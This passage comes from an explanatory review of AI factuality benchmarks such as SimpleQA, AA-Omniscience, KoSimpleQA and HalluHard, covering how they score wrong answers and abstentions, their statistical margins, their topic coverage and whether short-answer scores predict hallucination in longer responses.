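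Without the check, telling the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%. The other three models' accuracy changed by at most one point. Claude's reluctance to guess therefore accounted for nine points of the gap between it and the other models, which readers of an accuracy table would have mistaken for missing knowledge.

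### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues' proposal assumes that models will abstain more when the stated penalty rises. Their four models did abstain more, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

In other tests, models responded less to penalties or not at all. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 models 1,273 multiple-choice medical questions under five penalty conditions, including one that deducted 25 points for a wrong answer. No model ever abstained. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% to 20.8% at a penalty of 100. It still answered about four out of five questions, although at that penalty a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The paper suggests that models respond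 to penalties mainly when the questions are hard, which might explain the better results on SimpleQA. Models may also be more inclined to answer when they are given a list of options than when they are asked an open question.

The models do seem to have a sense of their own uncertainty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models reported about the same confidence at every penalty level, and that this confidence separated their better answers from their worse ones equally well at each level. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its answers. This measure was about ten times as strong a predictor of abstention as the difficulty of the question or the other factors tested. GPT-4o thus uses its confidence to decide whether to answer, but adjusts its threshold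 too little when the stakes change.

One remedy is to apply the threshold outside the model, using the confidence it reports. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) summarises earlier work in which this improved scores, although models hardly changed how often they abstained when the stated penalty changed. Developers can also train models with penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that a fixed penalty teaches only one threshold, so some researchers have trained a separate model for each penalty. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, those separate models beat an external threshold when penalties were high, while a single model trained to adapt to the stated penalty responded only weakly to it.

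These findings weaken the case for stating penalties in prompts as a quick fix. They do less to weaken the claim about incentives, which concerns what developers choose to train for. But the evidence for that claim is indirect. The SimpleQA experiment shows that a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject a useful method, not that any developer has done so.

Kalai and colleagues themselves raise the further objection that people seldom tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering, so a test without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use. The right penalty also varies with the subject, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for a lift. A stated penalty would not test whether a model can work out the right penalty from the question.

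### AA-Omniscience's index and hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience puts a penalty of 1 into its headline figure. If r is the number of partially correct answers, Jackson and colleagues define the Omniscience Index as:

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + i + r + n)

It runs from −100 to 100, and a score of 0 means that a model gave as many wrong answers as correct ones. Jackson and colleagues report a second figure alongside it:

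hallucination rate = i / (i + r + n)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model answered wrongly, when it could have abstained, on questions it did not get fully right. Readers can easily mistake this for the share of a model's answers that are false, which can be much higher or lower.

Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower hallucination rates in the original results, at 26%, because it usually abstained when it didn't know the answer. But its accuracy was only 16%. It gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining questions, or about 22% of all questions. Leaving partially correct answers aside, more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

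For a strong model, the confusion runs the other way. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard at the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with an index of 54, now renamed the net score, and had a hallucination rate of 11%. Its accuracy follows from those two figures. With both written as fractions, S for the score and H for the rate:

accuracy = (S + H) / (1 + H) = (0.54 + 0.11) / 1.11 ≈ 0.59

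The model answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. It abstained or gave a partially correct answer on the other 37% or so. About 7% of its definite answers were false, but the published rate is 11%.

The blog Live in the Future makes this mistake. It lists GPT-5.5 with 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate, divides the second figure by the first, and concludes that the model gives about 1.51 false answers for every correct one. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly, so the model gave false answers to 37% of all questions, or about 0.65 for each correct answer. The blog's comparison with Claude Opus 4.7 still holds because it lists both models with roughly the same accuracy, and GPT-5.5 would still give about 2.4 times as many false answers per correct one as Claude Opus 4.7.

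Comparing models by hallucination rate can mislead when their accuracy differs. Two models with a hallucination rate of 50% both give a wrong answer, instead of abstaining, on half of the questions they don't answer correctly. If one has an accuracy of 20% and the other 80%, the first gives wrong answers to 40% of all questions and the second to 10%.

The choice of measure also changes which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the November leaderboard, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions.

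Jackson and colleagues considered a penalty of 0.5 for a future version because they thought a penalty of 1 might be too harsh. With a penalty of 1, a model that abstained from every question would have scored 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they first tested. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions. By November 2026, models scored high enough that total abstention would be far from first place. A penalty of 0.5 would reduce the problem but not remove it, since total abstention would still score 0 but more models would score above it. It would also bring Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon almost level, at about 57 and 56. A model that never answers also gets an F-score of 0, but that is the lowest possible F-score.

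AA-Omniscience also tells models, before each question, that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. This instruction does not state the penalty, so a model can't work out that the threshold is 50%. SimpleQA's questions include no such instruction. A model's abstention rates on the two benchmarks therefore partly reflect the instructions, so a higher rate on AA-Omniscience does not show that the model is more aware of gaps in its specialist knowledge.

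### Measuring whether a model knows what it knows

A model can apply these thresholds only if it can estimate its chance of being right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is right on 75% of the questions for which it reports 75% confidence. Wei and colleagues tested the calibration of four OpenAI models on SimpleQA in two ways.

In one test, four models each gave their best guess and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. The answers were then grouped by confidence to compare each group's accuracy. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but all four models consistently overstated their chances of being correct. The larger models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, were better calibrated than o1-mini and GPT-4o mini.

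For the other test, they asked each question 100 times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and used the frequency of the most common answer as a measure of confidence. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model. For o1-preview the two were roughly equal, so an answer it gave 60 times out of 100 was right about 60% of the time. The researchers grouped the answers by string matching, so a model that worded the same answer in different ways could look less consistent than it was.

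Repetition gave a better estimate of o1-preview's accuracy than its reported confidence, which helps explain why a consistency check can work even for a model that reports too much confidence. But a model can be perfectly calibrated and know little, for example if it reports 5% confidence on every question and is right 5% of the time. A model also might not act on its confidence, as in the experiments with stated penalties. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest testing what they call behavioural calibration, by stating several thresholds and comparing how often the model is right and wrong at each.

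### How much of a difference is chance

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its creators could have asked, and a different sample would give slightly different scores. For an accuracy of a, written as a fraction, measured on N questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

±1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / N)

This formula gives the margins mentioned earlier, about ±1.5 points for SimpleQA and ±3 for SimpleQA Verified. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many.

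A penalised score has a wider margin because each question can move it in either direction. With p = 1, the margin is:

±1.96 × √(((c + i)/N − ((c − i)/N)²) / N)

For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA Verified, the margin of error is about ±6 points on the scale from −100 to 100. For Claude Opus 4, it is just under ±4, because the model abstained on most questions and so has fewer scores of 1 or −1. The 22.6-point gap between their scores is far too large to be due to chance. But o3 scored +3.9, only one point above Claude Opus 4, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

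Comparisons between two models are usually somewhat more precise than these margins imply, because both models answer the same questions and only the questions on which their results differ affect the gap. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 50.9% and o3 had 51.6%, a difference of seven questions out of 1,000. If exactly one model was right on 200 of those questions, the margin for the difference would be about ±2.8 points, compared with ±4.4 if the models had answered separate sets of questions. The 0.7-point gap is well within either margin.

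Repeating a test on the same questions measures only the randomness in the models' answers, not the error from the choice of questions. AA-Omniscience's scores were stable over ten runs, but a new set of questions could have changed them by more than the repeat runs did. For Claude 4.1 Opus, which led the original results with an index of 4.8, the sampling margin on 6,000 questions was about ±2 points.

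## Which facts, subjects and languages are covered

A benchmark's margin of error does not account for facts that its question writers would never have asked about. The single-answer rule excludes some of these facts. Others are missing because of where the writers looked, which questions they found easy to write, and which language they used.

### Questions without a single fixed answer

The table gives an example of each main kind of question that does not fit the rule. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the example about Zhu Qizhen, a Ming emperor who lost his throne and later regained it.

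| Kind of question | Example | Problem | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed fact | Which river is the longest in the world? | Most sources give the Nile, but some give the Amazon | Ask what a named source gives |
| Changing fact | Who is the US president? | The answer changes after elections | Ask who was president in 1995 |
| Several right answers | In what year did Zhu Qizhen ascend to the throne? | He did so in 1435 and again in 1457 | Ask about the first time |
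| Answer that depends on conditions | At what temperature does water boil? | The answer varies with air pressure | State the pressure |
| Cause or explanation | Why did the First World War begin? | Historians combine many causes in different ways | None |
| False premise | In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? | She won only two | Make "she won only two" the reference answer |

The first four kinds need only an extra detail. For example, the white background of the South Korean flag symbolises brightness, purity and national spirit, so the KoSimpleQA question about its meaning is worded to require all three.

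But adding a date or source to a question can change what it tests. Asking who was president in 1995 tests knowledge of history, not whether a model can detect that its information about the current president may be out of date, which matters more to someone asking today. Asking which river one encyclopedia lists as the longest leaves out the disagreement that a careful answer would mention.

The rule completely excludes only explanations. Two historians could give good but very different accounts of how the First World War began, so no short reference answer would fit both. A question about the date of Archduke Franz Ferdinand's assassination would be easy to grade, but a model can give the correct date without being able to explain why the assassination led to war.

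The rule allows questions with false premises, since a grader could easily compare a response with "she won only two". Such questions are missing because a writer who builds a question around a fact on a web page will normally assume only things that are true. A model that accepts every question's premise therefore loses almost no points for doing so on these benchmarks.

Benchmark builders also vary in how strictly they apply the rule. A question in FACTS Parametric asks for the boiling point of triphosgene, a chemical reagent, without stating the pressure. A chemist would assume normal atmospheric pressure, and Cheng and colleagues accept any answer from 203 to 206 °C to allow for differences between sources.

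### What SimpleQA's trainers asked about

Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to sort SimpleQA's questions by type of answer. Dates are 32.8% of the answers, people 24.1%, numbers 15.3% and places 9.9%, and the other 18.0% are miscellaneous. The three largest topics are science and technology (858 questions), politics (709) and art (550), which together make up almost half of the set.

The sources are less varied than the topics. Wikipedia supports about four in five questions. The next most common source is fandom.com, which hosts fan-written wikis about television series, games and films, and supports 410 questions. British university sites support 154, and the film database IMDb supports 121.

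Wei and colleagues don't report setting quotas for types of answer, and the writing rules alone would have favoured dates. Almost any encyclopedia article contains several. A question that asks for the "day, month, and year" makes the form of the answer clear, a second trainer can quickly find the same date, and the grader has little to interpret. Exact dates also help a question pass the difficulty filter, because a model may get the year of an event right but not the day. Names have most of the same advantages. A question about how a treaty changed a border would have taken more work to write and been more likely to fail the checks. Haas and colleagues suspect that trainers' incentives led them to write near-duplicates, and the same incentives would have encouraged questions that were easy to write.

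The mix of answer types can affect a model's score even if its accuracy on each type stays the same. A model that answers 30% of the questions about dates correctly and 50% of the rest would score 43.4% with SimpleQA's proportions, but 46% if dates made up only a fifth of the questions.

Haas and colleagues didn't want SimpleQA Verified to penalise models too heavily for one weakness, such as handling dates, so they cut questions from overrepresented groups. They prioritised balancing the types of answer, then the topics. Cutting could only change the proportions of the questions OpenAI's trainers had already written, and established encyclopedias still dominate the sources.

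The changes hardly affected the ranking of models. Among the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested on both sets, two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, and the published F-scores give a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. Four models' scores changed by a statistically significant amount. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost between 3.5 and 4.4 points, and o4-mini gained 2.9. The losses may be due to how the questions were selected rather than to the new balance of topics. Haas and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had missed, which would tend to lower the scores of GPT-4o and newer Claude models.

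### Choosing more useful facts

Jackson and colleagues wanted AA-Omniscience to test knowledge people use at work, not trivia. They chose six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. By their calculation, these domains accounted for 44% of US wages in 2024. They also looked for fields where people increasingly use language models and the work depends on precise facts. They divided the domains into 42 topics and favoured up-to-date sources, although fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information that first appeared in 2025.

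A field's share of wages does not show that a particular fact from it is worth remembering. One example question in AA-Omniscience's grading prompt is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The answer is Faulkner County. A lawyer who relied on the case would need to know what the court decided and why, and could look up the county if it mattered. But the court's reasoning takes several sentences to state, so a question writer who needs a short answer will tend to choose less useful facts like the county, even in a well-chosen field.

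Cheng and colleagues collected questions that reflect the interests of many users, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of the American detective series *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). They then removed the more popular topics and the easier questions, so the remaining set still covered things people ask about but was no longer a typical sample of their questions.

Requiring Wikipedia to support every answer narrows the set further, but it makes errors easier to interpret. Developers are widely assumed to train their models on Wikipedia, so a wrong answer probably means that the fact was in the training data but the model failed to retain or recall it. AA-Omniscience's specialist sources are less certain to be in the training data, but they cover material that an encyclopedia mostly leaves out, such as which version of a software library introduced a particular option.

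### How the ranking changes with the subject

AA-Omniscience's original results show how much a model's overall rank can differ from its rank in a single subject. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index overall and led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, was 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

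Some of these differences could be due to chance. The six domains average 1,000 questions each, and for a model with results like Claude 4.1 Opus's, the margin of error on that many questions is about ±5 points. A narrow lead in a domain may therefore mean little. Jackson and colleagues warn against using the 600 public questions to compare models by domain, since there are only about 100 per domain.

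One gap between models on Chinese SimpleQA is too large to explain in this way. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest overall F-score, 67.9%, just ahead of ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k at 65.3%. On questions about Chinese culture, however, Doubao scored 61.8% and o1-preview only 45.7%. These questions make up 323 of the 3,000, so they have little effect on the overall score. A rough calculation from the topic scores suggests that the two models would tie if Chinese culture made up a little under a quarter of the benchmark, so which model ranks first depends on how many questions each topic has.

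### Chinese SimpleQA

Yancheng He and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published Chinese SimpleQA within weeks of the English original. They used a language model to generate 10,000 questions and answers from text such as Wikipedia articles. They tested the questions on two Chinese and two American models and removed about 37% as too easy because all four models answered them correctly. Automatic checks, including a comparison of the answers with search results, removed another 2,840.

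Two annotators then searched for the answer to each remaining question, and each had to provide at least two links. A third settled any disagreement. He et al. kept a question only if the final human answer matched the machine's, which left about 3,000. This method combines the low cost of writing questions automatically with a check in which people research the answers themselves, something neither AA-Omniscience nor FACTS Parametric reports.

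The ranking differed considerably from the one on SimpleQA. Doubao-pro-32k rose from 12th to second and GPT-4 fell from third to ninth, while o1-preview was first on both. All the questions are in Chinese, so the topic results help to separate knowledge of the language from knowledge of the culture. Doubao did better than o1-preview on Chinese culture but worse in the other five topics, including natural science and the humanities.

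### KoSimpleQA

Ko and colleagues, from the Korean internet company Naver and Seoul National University, had people write new questions about Korea, on subjects from traditional holidays to recent variety shows. They thought that translating SimpleQA would not be enough, because many of its questions come from English-speaking cultures. One of the new questions is where *Parasite* comes in the sequence of South Korean films to pass 10 million admissions. The answer is 26th.

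The writers came from two crowdsourcing platforms, which each hired two to four people. They wrote 1,501 questions, and each platform's workers checked the other platform's questions. This removed 338, which Ko and colleagues report as an agreement rate of 77.48%. Researchers in language processing then rejected another 226, or 19.42% of the remainder, leaving 938. (The published counts are off by one.) Many of the problems they found were vague wording or answers that could change, which non-specialists often miss. Knowing a subject well is evidently not enough to write questions suitable for an automatic grader. Because there were so few writers, the questions may also reflect their personal interests.

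Ko and colleagues tested only open-weight models, none larger than 70 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of questions that the largest model in each family answered correctly. The last column shows the results after they translated KoSimpleQA into English.

| Model | SimpleQA | KoSimpleQA in Korean | KoSimpleQA in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.9% | 15.6% | 27.2% |
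| Gemma 3 27B | 9.5% | 28.3% | 27.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.7% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| VARCO 8B | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 4.1% | 17.2% | 14.9% |
| Kanana 1.5 8B | 3.6% | 27.7% | 10.6% |
| HCX SEED 14B | 2.4% | 31.6% | 8.5% |

Across the seven models, the rank correlation between SimpleQA and KoSimpleQA is −0.43, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Llama ranked first on SimpleQA and fifth on KoSimpleQA, while Naver's HCX SEED went from last to first. Naver helped to build KoSimpleQA, but one of the four models used to filter its questions by difficulty was also Naver's, which would tend to lower HCX SEED's score.

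Ko and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to cultural knowledge, but their translation experiment suggests that language matters at least as much. When the same questions about Korea were asked in English, HCX SEED came last again, and the rank correlation with SimpleQA was 0.79. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but the change is large.

HCX SEED scored lower in English partly because it declined to answer 44.9% of the English questions, compared with 6.1% of the Korean ones. With its reasoning mode on, it abstained on fewer than 2% in either language but still answered only 15.3% correctly in English and 34.0% in Korean. Llama's accuracy, by contrast, rose from 15.6% in Korean to 27.2% in English, so it must have stored many facts about Korea that it failed to produce when asked in Korean. A closed-book score in one language can therefore underestimate how many facts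 a model has stored.

### Other languages and regions

*Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) extends SimpleQA's approach to nine languages. Ko and colleagues point out that its dataset is not public and has relatively few questions per language, and that its difficulty filter is less strict than SimpleQA's.

*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) describes a competition that tests regional knowledge. In one track, systems answer short questions in the language of the question, and organisers compare the responses with answers from human annotators. A multiple-choice track offers options from different countries, so the correct choice depends on which region the question is about. Naming the region makes it possible to grade questions whose answers vary by place, and asking about many regions shows which ones a model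 knows less about.

### Whether a narrow sample can represent general knowledge

Defenders of these benchmarks could argue that the choice of facts matters little, because whatever helps a model remember more dates and names, such as its size, may also help it remember more law and chemistry. Jackson and colleagues did find that larger open-weight models tended to be more accurate on AA-Omniscience, and Ko and colleagues found much the same within model families on KoSimpleQA.

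Correlations between the English benchmarks support this argument up to a point. The 0.99 correlation between SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified is weak evidence, because the second is derived from the first. Comparing SimpleQA Verified with FACTS Parametric is more informative, because their questions have different origins. For the eight models with published results on both, the F-scores have a rank correlation of 0.93, and only the three weakest models change places.

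However, these eight models differ greatly in ability, with F-scores on SimpleQA Verified from 18.7% to 55.6%, so almost any test of knowledge would put most of them in the right order. Both benchmarks also rely heavily on Wikipedia. The correlation is weak evidence that either benchmark can predict performance on specialist material or show which of two similar models is better.

The gap between GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus was much larger on FACTS Parametric than on AA-Omniscience. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the FACTS questions correctly and Claude 33.2%, compared with 39% and 36% on AA-Omniscience. Different instructions about abstaining, and perhaps different reasoning settings, could account for some of this. But Claude's greater caution doesn't explain the whole gap on FACTS, because even on the questions it chose to answer, it got only 47.4% correct to GPT-5's 64.3%. Someone choosing a model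 for legal or technical work would have had good reason to pick GPT-5 based on the FACTS results, but much less reason based on AA-Omniscience's.

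## Whether short-answer scores predict accuracy in ordinary use

Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones. SimpleQA percentages will not match accuracy in ordinary use, because the benchmark's difficulty filter removed easier questions. But the scores could still be useful for comparing models if those that do best on short answers also make the fewest mistakes in explanations, reports and conversations.

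### How the link could break

A long response gives a model many more chances to be wrong. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, a response with 30 claims will be entirely correct only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). The model also chooses most of those claims itself, so it can give the fact the user wanted and still add false claims.

For each of about 1,500 image questions on the FACTS Leaderboard, Cheng and colleagues had annotators list the facts that a good answer must include. An automatic judge then checked whether a response covered those facts and whether it contradicted the list, the image or common knowledge. xAI's Grok 4 covered the essential facts in 57.8% of its responses and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 58.3%. But 65.0% of GPT-5.1's responses contained no contradiction, compared with 32.0% of Grok 4's. The judge agreed only moderately well with human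 annotators, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Errors can also build on each other. A model bases each sentence partly on the ones before it, so after giving a false date it may invent events to fit. It may also recall a fact correctly when asked directly but get it wrong in the middle of a longer task. Finally, many people use models that can search, and finding and reading a good source is a different skill from recalling facts.

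### The same facts asked alone and together

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tests whether the way a question is asked affects a model's recall. The researchers chose 600 English Wikipedia articles, half of them widely read and half obscure. For each article, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions and one long query asking for all five facts. The researchers checked all 3,600 items by hand and found problems in 77.

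The SLAQ test covered 16 open-weight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each fact against a reference answer, and it agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones. Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right. All the models except two of the smallest did better when the questions came one at a time.

For almost every model, 73% to 78% of facts received the same grade in both formats, which is well above chance. If the two grades were unrelated, a model that was right on 45% of the short questions and 40% of the long ones would get matching grades on only about 51% of the facts.

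But many of those matches are facts that the model got wrong both times. Suppose a model is right on 48% of the facts when asked about them separately and 42% when asked about them together, and its grades match on 75%. It was then right both times on 32.5%, so it would repeat only about two thirds of its correct short answers when the same question was part of a longer query.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues put more weight on a measure they call signed alignment, which is the share of facts a model got right both times minus the share it got wrong both times. It was negative for all 16 models, which they describe as their most critical finding. But facts that a model got right in only one format cancel out, so the measure reduces to:

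signed alignment = short accuracy + long accuracy − 1

It is negative whenever the average of the two accuracies is below 50%, so it shows that the questions were hard for these models but adds no information about their consistency.

The study also found that accuracy in the long answers fell steadily, from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once makes recall harder. Some of the decline may also be because o3-mini started with the most prominent facts in each article. The first question was probably easier than the rest, since 51.3% is higher than most models' overall accuracy on the short questions, and adding four more requests should not make a fact easier to recall. Comparing accuracy on the short questions by position would show how much of the decline comes from differences in difficulty.

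The evidence that errors lead to more errors has a similar problem. After four correct facts in a row, the models got the next one right 57% of the time, but after three wrong ones, only 24%. Differences between topics could produce almost the same numbers. Suppose a model knows 60% of the facts about popular topics and 20% of those about obscure ones, and no answer affects the next. Four correct answers nearly always mean that the topic is popular, so the chance of a fifth is about 60%. Three wrong answers usually mean that the topic is obscure, so the chance that the next answer is right is about 24%.

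The researchers also switched off components in four of the smaller models, one at a time, to find which ones each answer depended on. When a model got a fact right in both formats, its two answers relied on more similar sets of components than when it got the fact right in only one. A simple classifier using this similarity could tell the two groups apart about three quarters of the time, compared with half the time by guessing. This fits the idea that a longer query can lead a model to retrieve a fact in a different and less reliable way, although the measurements cover only 240 facts.

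SLAQ is good evidence that, at least in small models, a correct short answer does not guarantee that the model will give the same fact correctly in a longer one. But a query that asks for five listed facts is still much closer to a quiz than to a request for a report.

### Three-turn conversations with citations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on tasks closer to professional work. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. One legal question asks whether a witness may testify that a man accused of assault said the night before the assault that he was about to visit his mother in a distant city. Each conversation has three turns, with a second language model reading the first two responses and writing a follow-up question to each. Every question comes with an instruction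 to cite sources for factual claims.

To limit the cost, the researchers graded 100 conversations in each subject except programming, and at most five claims from each response. Grading takes four steps:

1. A language model extracts claims that the response links to a cited source.
2. For each claim, it searches the web up to five times and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. It downloads the full text of the likeliest sources, including PDFs, and picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
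4. It decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

In one claim that failed, a model cited Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its rules require answers that do not change. Someone who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the mistake.

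Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the judge reads the whole response instead. It counts the response as a hallucination if the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

The table shows the percentage of claims, or of whole responses for programming, that the judge counted as hallucinations.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
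|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Claude's average error rates of 60% without search and 30% with it combine three subjects graded by claim with programming, which was graded by whole response. On the three subjects graded by claim, its error rate fell from 71% to 31% with search, but its programming error rate did not improve. GPT-5.2 had a lower average than Claude without search but a higher one with it, so someone whose assistant can search would have chosen the wrong model from closed-book results, even on the same opening questions.

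Search mostly stopped the models from inventing sources. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a false or faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. Subtracting these figures from the totals gives the share of claims that cited a real source that did not support them. That share fell only from 47% to 46% for GPT-5.2, but from 45% to 23% for Claude. Fan and colleagues note that Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models could not open. Claude's advantage may therefore come partly from citing sources that are easier to read.

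Closed-book scores do not predict HalluHard results well across companies. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of the FACTS Parametric questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 only 30.6%, yet their average hallucination rates on HalluHard without search were almost equal, at 61.9% and 60.0%. Models from the same company ranked in the same order on both tests, with GPT-5 ahead of GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

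How the benchmarks score caution explains some of the mismatch between companies. Abstaining lowers a model's accuracy on FACTS Parametric, whereas HalluHard's judge skips expressions of uncertainty and grades only the remaining claims. But caution is unlikely to explain all of it. When Kalai and colleagues subtracted a point for each wrong answer on SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro still scored 43 and Claude Opus 4.5 only 7.

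HalluHard also offers some evidence that mistakes carry over from one turn to the next. Hallucination rates rose in later turns in the three subjects that require citations. Later in the conversation, models repeated between 4% and 20% of the false references from their first response to a research question, so repetition may explain only part of the rise. In programming, the rates fell because the follow-up questions tended to become narrower.

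A model's tendency to abstain may carry over to ordinary use less well than its knowledge does. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, such as the height of a mountain that does not exist. The models abstained much more often than they did in the long conversations. The comparison is rough, because many of the short questions had no answer and the long prompts requested citations, which pushed the models to make claims. Still, a model that often says "I don't know" on SimpleQA may be much less cautious when it writes a page.

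### What realistic grading costs in reliability

Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students extract and check just over 120 claims from ten research responses, which took about ten hours. The students agreed on whether a source supported a claim in 92.5% of cases. The automatic judge matched the verdicts they settled on in 87.9% of cases, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, an older checker that reads only search snippets.

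The judge therefore disagreed with people on about one claim in eight, compared with 2 in 300 in OpenAI's check of SimpleQA's grader. If the judge reversed 12% of verdicts in each direction, a model that truly hallucinated in 24% of its claims would appear to do so in 30%. The 87.9% agreement figure has a margin of error of about ±6 points and comes from only one of the four subjects.

Models on HalluHard do not all answer the same questions either, because the follow-up questions depend on what each model wrote. Web pages change or disappear, so an identical response could receive a different verdict next year. Grading against a stored reference answer avoids this problem. The judge also could not open the links that Google's search service returned, so Fan and colleagues had to leave out Gemini with search, one of the configurations readers would most want to compare.

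### Errors of fact and hallucinations

HalluHard and SimpleQA also define mistakes differently. SimpleQA compares a response with the truth, while HalluHard uses HalluLens's definition of hallucination, which depends on whether the model's training data or prompt supports the statement.

This definition is hard to apply because outsiders cannot see the training data. HalluLens builds its tasks from Wikipedia on the assumption that most leading models have trained on it. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned a claim from another source, so a conflict with Wikipedia does not prove that the model invented it. They use the model's own citations instead, because anyone can check whether a cited page exists and supports the claim.

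This rule can reverse the grade that SimpleQA would give, as in these possible responses to the question about the 2010 Rosenblatt Award:

| Response | SimpleQA | HalluHard's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The right name, citing a page that does not exist | Correct | Hallucination |
| The wrong name, accurately citing a page that makes the same mistake | Incorrect | Not a hallucination |
| The wrong name, citing a page that gives the right one | Incorrect | Hallucination |

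HalluHard's hallucination rate includes true claims with bad references and claims that their source only partly supports, so a rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the claims were false. The benchmark is therefore a sensible test for lawyers or researchers who have to rely on the citations. Because a model can get many facts right and still cite them badly, a poor match between SimpleQA and HalluHard scores is only partly a failure of short-answer accuracy to predict long-answer accuracy.

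### One leaderboard with four rankings

The FACTS Leaderboard allows a broader comparison because Cheng and colleagues ran the same 15 models on four tests: closed-book recall, questions that require search, long answers based on a supplied document, and questions about images. The published scores give the following rank correlations with closed-book recall.

| Test | Rank correlation with closed-book recall |
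|---|---|
| Search | 0.23 |
| Answers based on a document | 0.28 |
| Images | 0.54 |

With only 15 models, chance could easily produce the two lower correlations, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. The correlation for images is higher, perhaps because those questions also require knowledge of the world.

Individual models moved a long way. Gemini 2.5 Pro was second in recall and 13th in search, while GPT-5 mini was 14th in recall and seventh in search. Recall scores ranged from 15.8% to 76.4%, but search scores only from 60.0% to 83.8%. The questions differ, so the two ranges are not strictly comparable, but weak recall clearly did not stop GPT-5 mini from finding answers. (Models can get nearly all of SimpleQA right with search, too.)

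Two models ranked near the top on all four tests, Gemini 3 Pro in the top four and GPT-5 in the top five. A very high closed-book score may therefore be a sign of a model's general quality, but among models below the top, the score is little help in predicting the other results.

### Prompts that resemble real traffic

None of these benchmarks measures how often a model is wrong in everyday use, because their builders looked for hard questions. OpenAI has tried to measure this more directly. Its system card for GPT-5.2, the safety report released with the model, gives error rates on thousands of prompts designed to mirror real ChatGPT conversations, according to the news site Aigazine. A model with web access graded the responses.

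| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
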